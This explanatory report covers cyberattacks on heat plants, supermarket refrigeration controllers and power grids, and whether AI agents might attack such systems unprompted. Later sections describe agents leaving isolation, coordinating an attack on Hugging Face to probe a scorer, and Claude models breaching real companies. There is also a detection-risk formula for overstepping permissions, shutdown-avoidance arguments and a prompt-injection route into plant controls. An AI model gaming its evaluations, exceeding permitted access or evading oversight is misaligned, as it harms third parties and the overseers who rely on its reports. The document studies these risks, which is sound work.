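The attackers came closest to cutting off people's heating at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents and which CERT Polska did not discuss publicly until August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down there at about 7 a.m. Staff attributed the shutdowns to a mistake by contractors working on the site and began repairs at around 7:30. The attackers remained in the network until after 10 a.m. The plant was out of action only briefly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

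The attackers had started from one of the wind farms, not the office. A mobile router there connected the substation to the grid company's private data network for its own equipment. A controller at the heat plant used the same network. Because of a configuration error, any device on the network could contact any other, and the controller still had its factory-set password. From there the attackers could reach the plant's control network. They were already behind the plant's firewall when they tried to log in to it and failed.

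CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. It surveyed organisations with similar arrangements, found that the same error is common in Poland, and believes it is widespread abroad. A plant's layered defences protect only the routes shown on its network diagram. An AI agent that patiently tried every device within reach might be good at finding the others. This is a reason to take the Cooling Tower result seriously, even though the test had no defenders.

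The attack on the plant required little understanding of how it makes heat. The attackers spent a week exploring the network, then stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. The follow-up describes no attempt to make the process run dangerously and no interference with a safety system. Some motor drives were unaffected because the attackers tried to reach them in the wrong way, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete preparation. Staff recovered by resetting the controllers and restoring their programs from backups. A plant without those backups might have been down for days, as the Lviv heating company's service was in 2024.

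The attackers were probably a state-backed team. Help Net Security reports that analysts see a match with a Russia-linked group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* names Sandworm, another Russian state-backed group. The team had weeks of access and chose a midwinter day, but nobody in Poland went cold. To do more harm, an AI system would need either better knowledge of the plants or much luckier timing, and no published test has measured whether a model can acquire that knowledge by exploring a real control network.

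### AI that operators install themselves

An AI system may not have to break into a plant, because the people who run the plant can install the system themselves. It would then have access by permission, as it can when homeowners connect it to their household devices.

How much such a system could do depends on what it is allowed to change without approval. Some software only reads the plant's sensors and warns the operator that a pump is wearing out. It can mislead her, but it can't control the pump. Other software recommends a new set point and waits for her to accept it, which protects the plant as long as she checks the recommendations. After six months of good ones, she may stop checking. Software that changes the set point itself needs limits. A limit in the PLC, such as rejecting any water temperature below 60 degrees, holds whatever the AI system sends, while a limit written in the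 AI system's instructions holds only as long as the system follows them. The same issue arises in large office buildings, which often have nobody in a control room at night to notice a strange command.

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to ClearanceJobs, the advice sets out four principles and uses the Purdue model as its framework.

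The agencies accept that AI can save money and improve decisions. The risks CISA names include drift over time in models of the industrial process and bypasses of safety processes, neither of which requires an attacker.

Drift happens when the plant changes but the software's model of it stays the same. Suppose a program learns in October how much gas the boilers burn to reach a given temperature. By February, scale has built up in the pipes and the engineers have replaced a pump, so the old relationship no longer holds. The program may then cut the gas too far on the coldest night of the year, even though all its calculations look correct.

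A plant manager might create a bypass for convenience. Safety shutdowns are expensive, and some are false alarms, so the manager might let the AI system restart the boilers by itself after a shutdown. The separate safety system would still cut off the gas, but the AI system would turn it back on. Without changing any wiring, the manager would have given the AI system a way to override the safety system, which the plant's designers had kept separate.

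An AI agent could weaken the firewall between the two networks if it reads maintenance reports and emails on the office network and also sends set points to controllers on the control network. An outsider who planted text in a supplier's report might then influence a boiler without direct access to the control network, much as Nassi and colleagues switched on a boiler through a calendar invitation. The resulting commands would pass through the firewall as part of the agent's usual traffic.

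The staff might not recognise the result as an attack. At the Polish heat plant, they blamed the contractors, which was reasonable because contractors were working there that day. In a plant where an AI system makes hundreds of small adjustments a day, staff would have even more innocent explanations to choose from, such as a drifting model, a bad sensor or an update from the supplier. If one supplier ran the same agent for a hundred plants, a single fault or hijacked account could affect all of them before staff at any plant had worked out what was wrong.

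## How much physical damage can hijacked devices do?

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers made the refrigeration equipment at about 700 French retail sites heat food instead of cooling it. They spoiled large amounts of stock and caused at least 15 fires, according to *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. Three weeks later, somebody did the same to fewer shops across Europe. An attack on an electricity grid through household appliances could do much more harm, but so far researchers have only simulated one.

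### How a freezer can heat food

A refrigerator moves heat with a fluid that absorbs it in coils inside the cabinet and releases it through coils outside. Ice builds up on the inner coils and blocks the airflow, so the controller periodically runs a defrost cycle to melt it, as The Indian Express's *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe* explains. Many commercial cabinets have an electric heater for this.

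The attackers changed the defrost settings. They reportedly extended one cycle to eight hours at an Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, raising the temperature to about 50°C, according to DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026). Báo Mới, a Vietnamese news site, mentions a report that the cycle had previously lasted one hour.

Whether the food thaws depends on how long the defrost lasts. As a rough calculation, suppose a cabinet holds 100 kilograms of frozen food, of which 70 kilograms is ice, and has a 2-kilowatt heater. Melting the ice takes about 6.5 kilowatt-hours, so the heater would need more than three hours even if all its heat went into the food. A one-hour defrost supplies less than a third of that energy before cooling restarts. An eight-hour defrost supplies 16 kilowatt-hours, enough to thaw everything and leave it warm even if much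 of the heat escapes.

Switching the freezers off would have done less damage. A freezer without power can't get warmer than the room around it, and the US Department of Agriculture tells households that a full one keeps food frozen for about two days if the door stays shut. Open supermarket cabinets warm up faster than that, but one night without power would still have ruined much less food than a night of heating.

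A refrigeration controller also has a management page where technicians set temperatures, defrost schedules and alarms, so the attackers did not have to work out what unlabelled numbers meant, as intruders in a factory often must. An intruder needs to know little more than what a defrost does. DomainTools notes that the whole attack may consist of valid commands sent by an unauthorised person, which makes it hard to distinguish from maintenance.

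### How the attackers got in

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, said that attackers had compromised refrigeration controllers from more than one maker. Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* lists the AK-SM and AK-SC ranges from the Danish company Danfoss, along with Copeland and Dixell xweb systems. The first alert, CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), had named only Danfoss.

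Shops connect these controllers to the internet so that contractors can check temperatures remotely, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. One controller can supervise many cabinets, so an intruder may need only one login for a whole shop. Much of the equipment was old. Danfoss stopped supporting the AK-SC355 in 2016 and the AK-SM800 in 2021, according to Báo Mới.

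Officials have given different accounts of the break-ins. Liz Lloyd, the UK's cyber minister, said the attackers in France had exploited known vulnerabilities. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French fridges were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords". The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* carried both statements. Báo Mới reports that Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the French Senate on 21 October that the causes were unprotected connections and weak passwords, and that the attackers had not used the published software flaws that some outside analysts had linked to the case.

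Strubel's account of the October attack is the most reliable, since his agency investigated the French shops. The method may have been different in November. According to TechCentral.ie, Copeland confirmed that attackers had targeted some of its xweb controllers, and it linked this to flaws it had already disclosed.

Finding the controllers was easy. French intelligence services say the attackers used a Chinese-made scanning tool to search the public internet for refrigeration units, according to UA.News' *Франція пов’язала атаку на морозильники супермаркетів з Іраном*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. Security companies run similar scans, and their counts give some idea of how many targets there were:

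- Censys found 2,991 Danfoss management panels on the open internet on 11 October, 1,825 of them in France, according to Báo Mới.
- Reuters found at least 4,500 Danfoss web interfaces two days later, according to Abasto's *FBI Warns of Supermarket Freezer Hacks, Urges 8 Fixes*.
- Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries, according to Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*.

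These totals differ partly because Censys counted one Danfoss product, Reuters counted web pages from the same maker, and Forescout presumably counted equipment from several makers. None of the totals shows how many controllers had weak passwords. If each French shop had one Danfoss panel, the attackers got into roughly two in five of the panels Censys saw in France, but the true share is probably lower because some of the 700 sites used other makers' equipment.

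By any of these counts, exposed controllers are a tiny share of the world's billions of connected devices, but there were enough of them to disrupt 7 percent of a large country's supermarkets in one night.

### What happened in France on 12 October

Temperatures in supermarket fridges reached 50°C for about six hours during a cyberattack, though they varied between shops, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Jeremy Beziaud, who manages an Intermarché in Normandy, found freezers at 40°C and a fan unit in the fish cold room at 70°C. His monitoring teams had warned him of odd temperatures that morning, and he first thought only his shop was affected.

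Beziaud's equipment was running again later the same day. He had thrown out €3,000 worth of products and told The Business Times that replacing them would take nearly a week. Stores with badly damaged cabinets may have waited longer, because engineers would have had to inspect or replace the equipment before restarting it.

An early estimate in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* put the number of affected shops at 150 to 200 for Intermarché and almost 100 for Coopérative U. By that Monday evening, Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) was reporting at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and more than 100 from Coopérative U. Carrefour later counted 80 of its own. CERT-FR's report also lists small butchers, a slaughterhouse and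 food factories among the victims.

CERT-FR links the same attack to several small hydroelectric plants, where the attackers targeted Schneider Electric equipment. The effects there were moderate, and much smaller than those on the freezers.

Loss estimates vary widely. Intermarché reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in a day. Even €20 million would average about €67,000 for each of its 300 shops, more than twenty times what Beziaud threw away. The French foreign ministry used the same phrase for the food spoiled at all 700 sites, according to The Tribune's *Unable to manage fridges*, and €20 million would average about €29,000 per site. Intermarché's figure may include lost sales and repairs, or Beziaud's loss may have been unusually small.

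The French attack was unusual because it posed a physical danger. Other cyberattacks on retailers have cost more without interfering with freezers. In 2025, attackers disrupted the online services of the British retailer Marks & Spencer for four months, which contributed to an estimated £300 million fall in its operating profit, The Business Times reports.

The early reports of fires were hard to assess, and on 12 October the Paris prosecutor's office said only that its investigation would establish how the attack was linked to the fires victims had reported. Four weeks later, CERT-FR published a much firmer count of at least 15. CERT-FR calls them *départs de feu*, which means that fires started but doesn't indicate how far they spread. About one site in fifty had one. That is a small share, but an attacker who could reach ten thousand such sites might cause 200 fires in a night, which fire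 brigades would have to handle all at once.

### The attacks of 2 November

The next wave came early on Monday 2 November. That day, Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026) reported at least eight affected countries. Infosecurity Magazine listed nine: Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. By 3 November, AFP's count had reached at least 11, including Germany, Romania and the United Kingdom, according to Exame (2026).

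Reports of trouble came from more countries than in October but from far fewer shops. Abasto counted more than 115 affected stores in six of the countries. About 40 belonged to Ahold Delhaize in Belgium and Luxembourg, 23 to the Swedish chain ICA, and 13 to SuperValu in Ireland.

Intruders attacked an ICA store in Stockholm at about 2 a.m. and set its fridges and freezers to 50°C. Employees noticed only hours later. "Everything is destroyed", the sales manager told Reuters, according to Cybernews. Abasto reported that an ICA manager told Swedish television that staff could not reset the freezers. The owner of a Belgian butchery chain found fridges at up to 18°C and lost about €15,000 worth of meat. One Belgian supermarket threw away food worth roughly €100,000, according to ChannelNews' *Freezer Hacking Spreads to US As Pentagon Investigates Suspected Cyberattacks*.

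Some of the most alarming temperatures in the news were settings, which a cabinet may never reach. The intruder at the Athens butcher's shop set the temperature to 150°C, but staff who started work at 4 a.m. noticed the change, and the meat survived. How hot the food gets depends on the heater's power, the amount of stock and how long it takes someone to intervene.

The attackers also altered temperature controls at three sites of France's national blood service, apparently through an outside company that supplied its refrigeration equipment. Alarms alerted the staff, who moved the blood to other cold storage before any of it spoiled. DomainTools credits independent monitoring, which can still raise an alarm when an intruder controls the refrigerator.

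### Why most shops kept their food

Carrefour Belgium reported disruption at about 15 of its 700 stores (2 percent), and Coop in Sweden had trouble at six of around 800 (less than 1 percent). Most of the unaffected shops had a different kind of connection, and none had special technology.

ICA said that all 23 of its affected stores had connected their equipment outside its centrally managed network, according to TechCentral.ie. Cybernews reports the same about the affected shops in Finland's Kesko group, where only a handful of 1,100 stores had irregular temperatures. The five affected Spar shops in Belgium belonged to independent owners with their own refrigeration systems. Head offices seem to have protected the equipment they knew about, while individual shopkeepers and their contractors had set up theirs separately.

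After the October attack, many operators disconnected their controllers. By early November, Censys could see only about 1,000 of the Danfoss panels worldwide, a third of the number it had found on 11 October. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel had secured about 90 percent of its installations, but some of the remaining 10 percent were in shops that the attackers hit on 2 November, three weeks after the October attack.

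British firms escaped almost entirely. The country's refrigeration industry mostly uses different equipment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Britain Quietly Plugs Supermarket Freezer Hole After Hackers Cooked Fridges Across Europe* (2026), which draws on reports by the BBC and The Record. Attackers reached three meat suppliers through Copeland controllers. At a fruit and vegetable wholesaler, staff saw a fridge switch to defrost and unplugged it. None of these businesses lost stock. Britain may have been protected more by luck than by security, since the BBC also reported that consultants had since found a flaw in British refrigeration systems and that the industry had fixed it.

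Elsewhere, people regained control by cutting the connection. The Athens butcher and his neighbours switched off the Wi-Fi to their units. Sabcobel's chief executive called out technicians at 1 a.m., and they worked through the night and morning to take units off the network. Sending technicians is fast enough for a few dozen shops, but 50 engineers spending an hour at each of 700 shops would need 14 hours without a break, and most of the frozen food would be lost before they arrived.

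Alarms made a great difference, but accounts differ on whether the attackers switched them off. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* says the attackers disabled automated alerts in France. But Beziaud's monitoring team did warn him, so they cannot have disabled the alerts in every shop. Báo Mới says the attackers lengthened the defrost so that alarms would not sound in time. This would make sense if a controller ignores high temperatures during defrosting, which it might have to do to avoid a false alarm in every cycle.

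A more careful attacker could have hidden the rise in temperature. In August 2026 the security firm Claroty described flaws in two widely used controllers, the Danfoss AK-SM 800A and the Copeland XWEB Pro. An intruder could use them to change the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures, according to Food & Drink Business. Both makers have released corrected software, but Forescout found that 80 percent of the AK-SM 800A services it observed were still running outdated versions with known flaws. A shop with such a controller and no separate thermometer might not notice an attack until its food had spoiled.

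### Who did it, and whether they used AI

On 9 November, French officials blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. They cited the servers behind the attack, its similarity to the unit's earlier operations and traces of Farsi, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Paris prosecutors are seeking international arrest warrants. According to CERT-FR, the unit had claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment, among other targets, in March and April.

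Iran denies responsibility. The European Commission acknowledged France's accusation without confirming it, according to IBTimes UK's *Unable To Manage Fridges*. On 4 November, two pro-Russian groups claimed the attacks in a video that contained only information that was already public. DomainTools considers neither France's case nor the groups' claim independently verified, and thinks almost anyone who found the controllers could have carried out the attacks. The French evidence is better than the video, but outsiders can't check most of it.

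Nobody has officially attributed the November attacks, and as of late that month it was unclear whether the people behind the first attack were responsible. The similarity is weak evidence that they were, since by then it was widely known how the first attack worked. In August, freezers at six or more shops on military bases in the United States unexpectedly went into defrost, and two months later the authorities still hadn't said whether an intruder was the cause.

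Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said that there was no evidence the attack used AI and that "the techniques did not require it". Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it was not an AI attack. Both spoke on 3 November, before France named a suspect, but nothing in the French findings contradicts them. An attacker could have asked a chatbot for help without leaving any trace in a freezer, so investigators can't rule out every use of AI. Carignan's second point is more informative, because AI could add little to an attack this simple.

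The October attack met all five conditions. People supplied the purpose, and weak passwords gave them access. Coordination was easy because a simple program can send similar settings to hundreds of similar controllers. The physical effect is clear. Persistence is less obvious, since some shops had their equipment back within hours, but the attackers needed to keep control only until the food spoiled, which restoring the cooling could not undo.

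An AI system could probably repeat the attack if told to. Guan and colleagues' worm found known flaws and reused passwords on an unfamiliar network, which is harder than logging in to a controller with its factory password.

### Cut-outs, keys and plugs

Physical parts limit what any command can do. A thermal cut-out is a switch or fuse near a heater that breaks the circuit when the heater gets too hot. In one common type, a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts bends as it warms and opens the switch. The cut-out has no software, so an intruder can't change its temperature limit over a network.

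Cut-outs help prevent fires and protect equipment, but not necessarily its contents. A heater can thaw a whole freezer without getting hot enough to trip the cut-out. Cut-outs also don't prevent every fire. The 15 fires in France suggest that in some cabinets the cut-out was missing or broken, or that something nearby caught fire at a temperature the cut-out allowed. According to Abasto, US agencies have warned that forcing refrigeration equipment to heat continuously can create a fire hazard and shorten the equipment's life.

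A cut-out also doesn't protect against cold. If an intruder switches off the heating in January, the heater stays well within its safe temperature range. The house needs a separate device that turns the heating on when the temperature drops. An intruder may be able to change a software setting such as Nest's minimum temperature, but couldn't remotely change an old-fashioned frost thermostat wired separately to the boiler.

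A manual override works only if it bypasses the part that the intruder controls. A metal key can open many electronic locks even when the software keeps them locked. A thermostat button, however, often only sends a request to the same small computer that takes commands from the internet. In 2022, Xcel customers whose thermostats were locked remotely could not override the setting from the thermostat itself.

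Unplugging a hijacked device stops it, and the British wholesaler's staff lost no stock because they did this in time. But someone has to be there to do it, and nobody was when the Stockholm shop's freezers heated up at 2 a.m. The same problem would arise in a holiday home in winter, a warehouse at the weekend or a flat whose only occupant can't get out of bed. Many heaters and large refrigeration units have no plug, so someone would have to find the right switch on the fuse board.

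Unplugging a hijacked device stops it from doing harm but doesn't restore the service it provided. An unplugged freezer stays cold for a while, which gives the owner time to find another freezer, as the French blood service did. A family with an unplugged heat pump needs another source of heat, and if an attacker has disabled every heat pump in the district, the shops will soon run out of fan heaters.

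In a single household with someone at home, most hijacked appliances are a nuisance that the occupants can end within minutes. The danger is greater when nobody is there or when losing the device's normal function is itself harmful. Occupants might also be unable to stop an attack on a power grid, because it could be over before anyone noticed that an appliance was on.

### Switching on a million heaters at once

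Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as people are using at each moment. If demand suddenly rises, generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe. Other plants then increase their output to restore the balance. The operators of continental Europe's shared grid keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors.

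Someone who switched on 3,000 MW of appliances in the same few seconds could use up that reserve. With 2-kilowatt heaters, this would take 1.5 million of them. The number depends heavily on the kind of device, as this calculation with round, typical power ratings shows:

| Device | Assumed power | Number needed for 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| TV streaming box | 5 W | 600 million |
| Robot vacuum cleaner, charging | 30 W | 100 million |
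| Electric heater | 2 kW | 1.5 million |
| Heat pump | 3 kW | 1 million |
| Home solar inverter | 5 kW | 600,000 |
| Electric car charger | 7 kW | about 430,000 |

The two million or so TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet would therefore add only 10 MW, a three-hundredth of the reserve, so even an enormous botnet can be useless against a grid. The 22,000 thermostats in Xcel's scheme might control 66 MW if each air conditioner used 3 kilowatts. That is several times the Kimwolf total, from about a hundredth as many devices.

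The attacker would need more devices than the table shows, because he can't switch on a heater that is already running. If one in five is on, he needs about 1.9 million heaters to add 3,000 MW of demand, or 7.5 million to cut demand by the same amount. A car charger draws power only if a car is plugged in and its battery has room. All the devices must also respond within seconds and be on the same grid. If the commands arrived over ten minutes, demand would rise much as it does on an ordinary winter evening, and operators would have time to start more power stations.

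Using up the reserve does not by itself black out a continent. In continental Europe, if the frequency keeps falling and reaches 49 hertz, automatic equipment starts to disconnect some customers (load shedding) so that the rest of the grid can recover. Operators can usually reconnect those customers much sooner than they could restart a grid that had collapsed.

### What the grid simulations found

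*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) was among the first papers to study this kind of attack in detail. It first used a small textbook model of a grid in the western United States, with three generators. When demand rose suddenly by 30 percent, or about 90 MW, all three generators disconnected to prevent damage. An attacker could cause that increase with about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. These numbers are low because the model grid is tiny. In continental Europe, a 90 MW increase would use up only 3 percent of the grid's reserve.

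The researchers' more worrying result came from a model of the whole Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. They raised demand by 1 percent, which would take about 210,000 air conditioners, or one for every 67 households in Poland. The extra current overloaded some power lines, which shut down. Their current then moved to other lines and overloaded those too, until 263 lines had failed and the grid could no longer supply 86 percent of demand.

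A 1 percent rise in demand is well within what grids handle every day, so the result must depend on how close the lines already were to their limits and how suddenly the demand rose. The number of hijacked devices alone therefore can't predict the damage. An attacker who knew which lines were under strain might do more damage with 200,000 air conditioners in the right places than with a million spread across Europe.

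Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied a year later in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They used a much larger model, of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), and modelled in detail how the grid's protective equipment would react at each stage. They also devised stronger attacks than those in the earlier study. Some of these split the grid into separate parts or forced it to cut power to some customers, but the protections let it withstand a wide variety of attacks without a complete blackout.

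The second study is the better guide to a large, well-run grid, because protective equipment largely determines whether one failure leads to the next. But the study does not show that every grid is safe. An island or a small country with weak links to its neighbours has less reserve and fewer alternative routes for the current. Protective equipment can also be badly adjusted, and real grids sometimes fail in ways that nobody had modelled. Even the outcome in the study would not be mild for everyone, because load shedding would deliberately cut power to some households.

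Both studies also assume that an attacker already controls hundreds of thousands of powerful appliances in one region, which nobody is known to have done.

Solar panels may offer an easier way to reach the necessary power. Each installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' current into the kind the grid uses, and many inverters take commands from their maker's servers. On a sunny day almost all of them are producing at once, so an attacker could remove supply by switching them off, without having to worry about how many were already on.

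In *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study for the solar industry's trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV concluded that control of 3,000 MW of solar capacity could have significant consequences for Europe's grid. More than a dozen manufacturers each had well over that amount installed. Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025) reported 46 new flaws in products from three inverter makers. It calculated that an attacker would need to control about 4,500 MW, less than 2 percent of Europe's solar capacity, to push the grid's frequency down to 49 hertz.

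Both figures assume that an attacker already controls the inverters. The attackers in Poland had to reach the equipment at each of 30 wind and solar sites, but someone who took over a large inverter maker's servers could avoid going site by site. Time of day would still limit the attack, because solar inverters without batteries produce nothing after dark, when a winter grid is often under the most strain.

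## Would an AI system do this without being told?

People chose to attack the French freezers and the Polish wind farms. An AI system would do something similar on its own only if harming owners were its goal or helped it complete some other task. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. They did it to finish tasks that people had given them, and there is no sign that harm was their goal.

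### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to share several of these goals, whatever they were built for. His list, as restated in *Institutional AI* (2026), includes self-improvement, self-protection, gaining resources and preventing changes to one's own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence and holds that a few instrumental goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

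A common example is a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and it would calculate none after someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to gather computers and to act against anyone who might stop it, even though its goal doesn't involve people.

If the system has a month to work and its owner switches it off after ten days, it loses about two thirds of the digits it could have produced. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that stopping early hurts any goal that takes time to achieve. Gallow objected that agents with randomly selected desires would only lean towards choices that keep them running, and might not make them. The paper replies that the need to keep running comes from the goal itself, so it doesn't matter how goals are distributed. But the paper accepts that an agent with a reason to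 avoid being switched off won't necessarily act on that reason, because the agent may have a stronger one to leave the switch alone.

The stronger reason for an agent to stay within its permissions could be the risk of getting caught. Let *a* be the chance that it finishes its task if it stays within them, *b* the chance if it oversteps them and nobody notices, and *d* the chance that somebody notices and stops it for good. Overstepping improves its chance of finishing only if (1 − *d*) × *b* is greater than *a*, so *d* must be less than 1 − *a*/*b*.

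If overstepping would raise an agent's chance of success from 80 to 85 percent, it is worth doing only when the risk of getting caught is below about 6 percent. If the task is nearly hopeless and overstepping would raise the chance from 5 to 10 percent, any risk below 50 percent is worth taking. These numbers are invented, and real models don't follow such a formula. Their training also gives them other considerations, such as rules against hacking. But the calculation shows why an agent with an impossible task might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

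Two recent papers question whether the general argument supports the conclusions people often draw from it. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues had shown mathematically that in certain environments the best strategies tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls this unsurprising but says that more argument is needed to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A heating agent that keeps its access token after its job has ended is preserving an option, but it would need further reasons to try to take control of the neighbours' thermostats.

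*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap. Self-preservation may be useful for many goals, but the conclusion that people would find it catastrophically difficult to shut an AI system down requires much stronger premises. The theory gives a reason to watch for agents that gather resources or avoid being stopped, but it doesn't show that they would need networked home or industrial devices to do so.

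### Television boxes or rented servers

Household devices are a poor source of computing power. The two million TV boxes in Anthropic's estimate for a self-replicating model have at most the computing power of about 40 H100 chips. At an assumed price of $3 an hour each, renting 40 H100s costs about $2,900 a day, and an AI system with a stolen cloud account wouldn't have to pay. Servers also have fast connections to one another, and people are less likely to unplug them.

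The gap between gadgets and servers may narrow. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's researchers expect the computing power in everyday gadgets to keep growing while the models a worm would need keep shrinking. But servers are improving too, so gadgets would have to improve faster than servers to become the better choice.

Household devices would be more useful to a system that wanted to avoid being stopped. A cloud company can close an account, but nobody can switch off devices in two million homes. Such a system might therefore accept slow hardware to make itself harder to stop.

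That insurance lasts only while the owners don't notice. The people running Kimwolf left televisions working and held about two million devices. Whoever heated the French freezers lost many potential targets within weeks, because operators disconnected their controllers. A saboteur may not mind, since he has already done the damage and may have wanted the publicity too, but an AI system that was collecting computers would lose them and gain nothing.

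One exception is a system that engineers are about to shut down, which might delay them by cutting off their heat or electricity. But the system would have to know which buildings mattered and already control them, and even then the attack would give the engineers another reason to shut it down quickly.

A likelier exception is a task that involves the devices themselves. Suppose an electricity company tells an agent to cut demand by 60 megawatts on a freezing evening, and customers keep turning their heating back up. If the agent can lock thermostats, as Xcel did in 2022, locking them is an obvious way to reach the target. It would then be controlling devices against their owners' resistance, which meets the purpose condition even if the agent has no hostility toward the customers.

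### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. They hadn't intended this, but it left many agents with an impossible task.

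OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

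The agents had already worked out what their flags must be, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They sought information about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had.

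The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. They knew the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One called it malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would be social engineering, or manipulating a person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

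The attack fits the part of the argument about instrumental goals that concerns seeking resources better than it fits the other part. Two thirds of the 100 agents were interested in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later. The group also took over a machine that another company's customer had rented in the cloud and used it as a base.

Their behaviour was less consistent with a drive to stay switched on. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others, and one crashed permanently afterwards. Many volunteers had little of their budget left or thought they had already failed, so they had little to gain by staying on. This is compatible with Omohundro's argument, which treats survival only as a means to other goals, but it counts against the idea that any capable AI system will try to stay on regardless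 of its circumstances.

METR's findings are also the best evidence so far that large numbers of agents can coordinate without a human in charge. One agent took over a predecessor's notes and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others specialised in parts of the attack and agreed on signals for holding or vetoing an action. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours beforehand joined in. By contrast, the three household agents that Zhan and colleagues studied couldn't keep their shared information consistent.

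The agents had advantages that a mixed collection of home assistants would lack. About 95 percent ran on the same research model, all had the same kind of task, and they shared one message board. They still duplicated work and came into conflict, and during the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Activity dropped sharply after many runs ended at once on 12 July, including those of all 11 agents METR identified as the main coordinators. Nobody knows why the runs ended, but the drop suggests that the group relied on a few members.

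The counts of motives are less certain than they look, because METR had to use AI agents for most of the reading and did not check these classifications in detail. The agents ran on a model that had itself taken part in the attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. That is reasonable given the scale and coordination of the attack, but the incident is weak evidence of hostility towards people.

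### Three breached organisations and 19 unsanctioned actions

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The task was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

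The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In all four runs it eventually recognised the system as real but did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.
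- An internal research model compromised one company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* draws the same conclusion about both companies' incidents. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this reading, and METR had not yet reviewed the transcripts when Anthropic published. Still, a model that wanted to break into companies for its own purposes would have no reason to stop when it learned that one was real.

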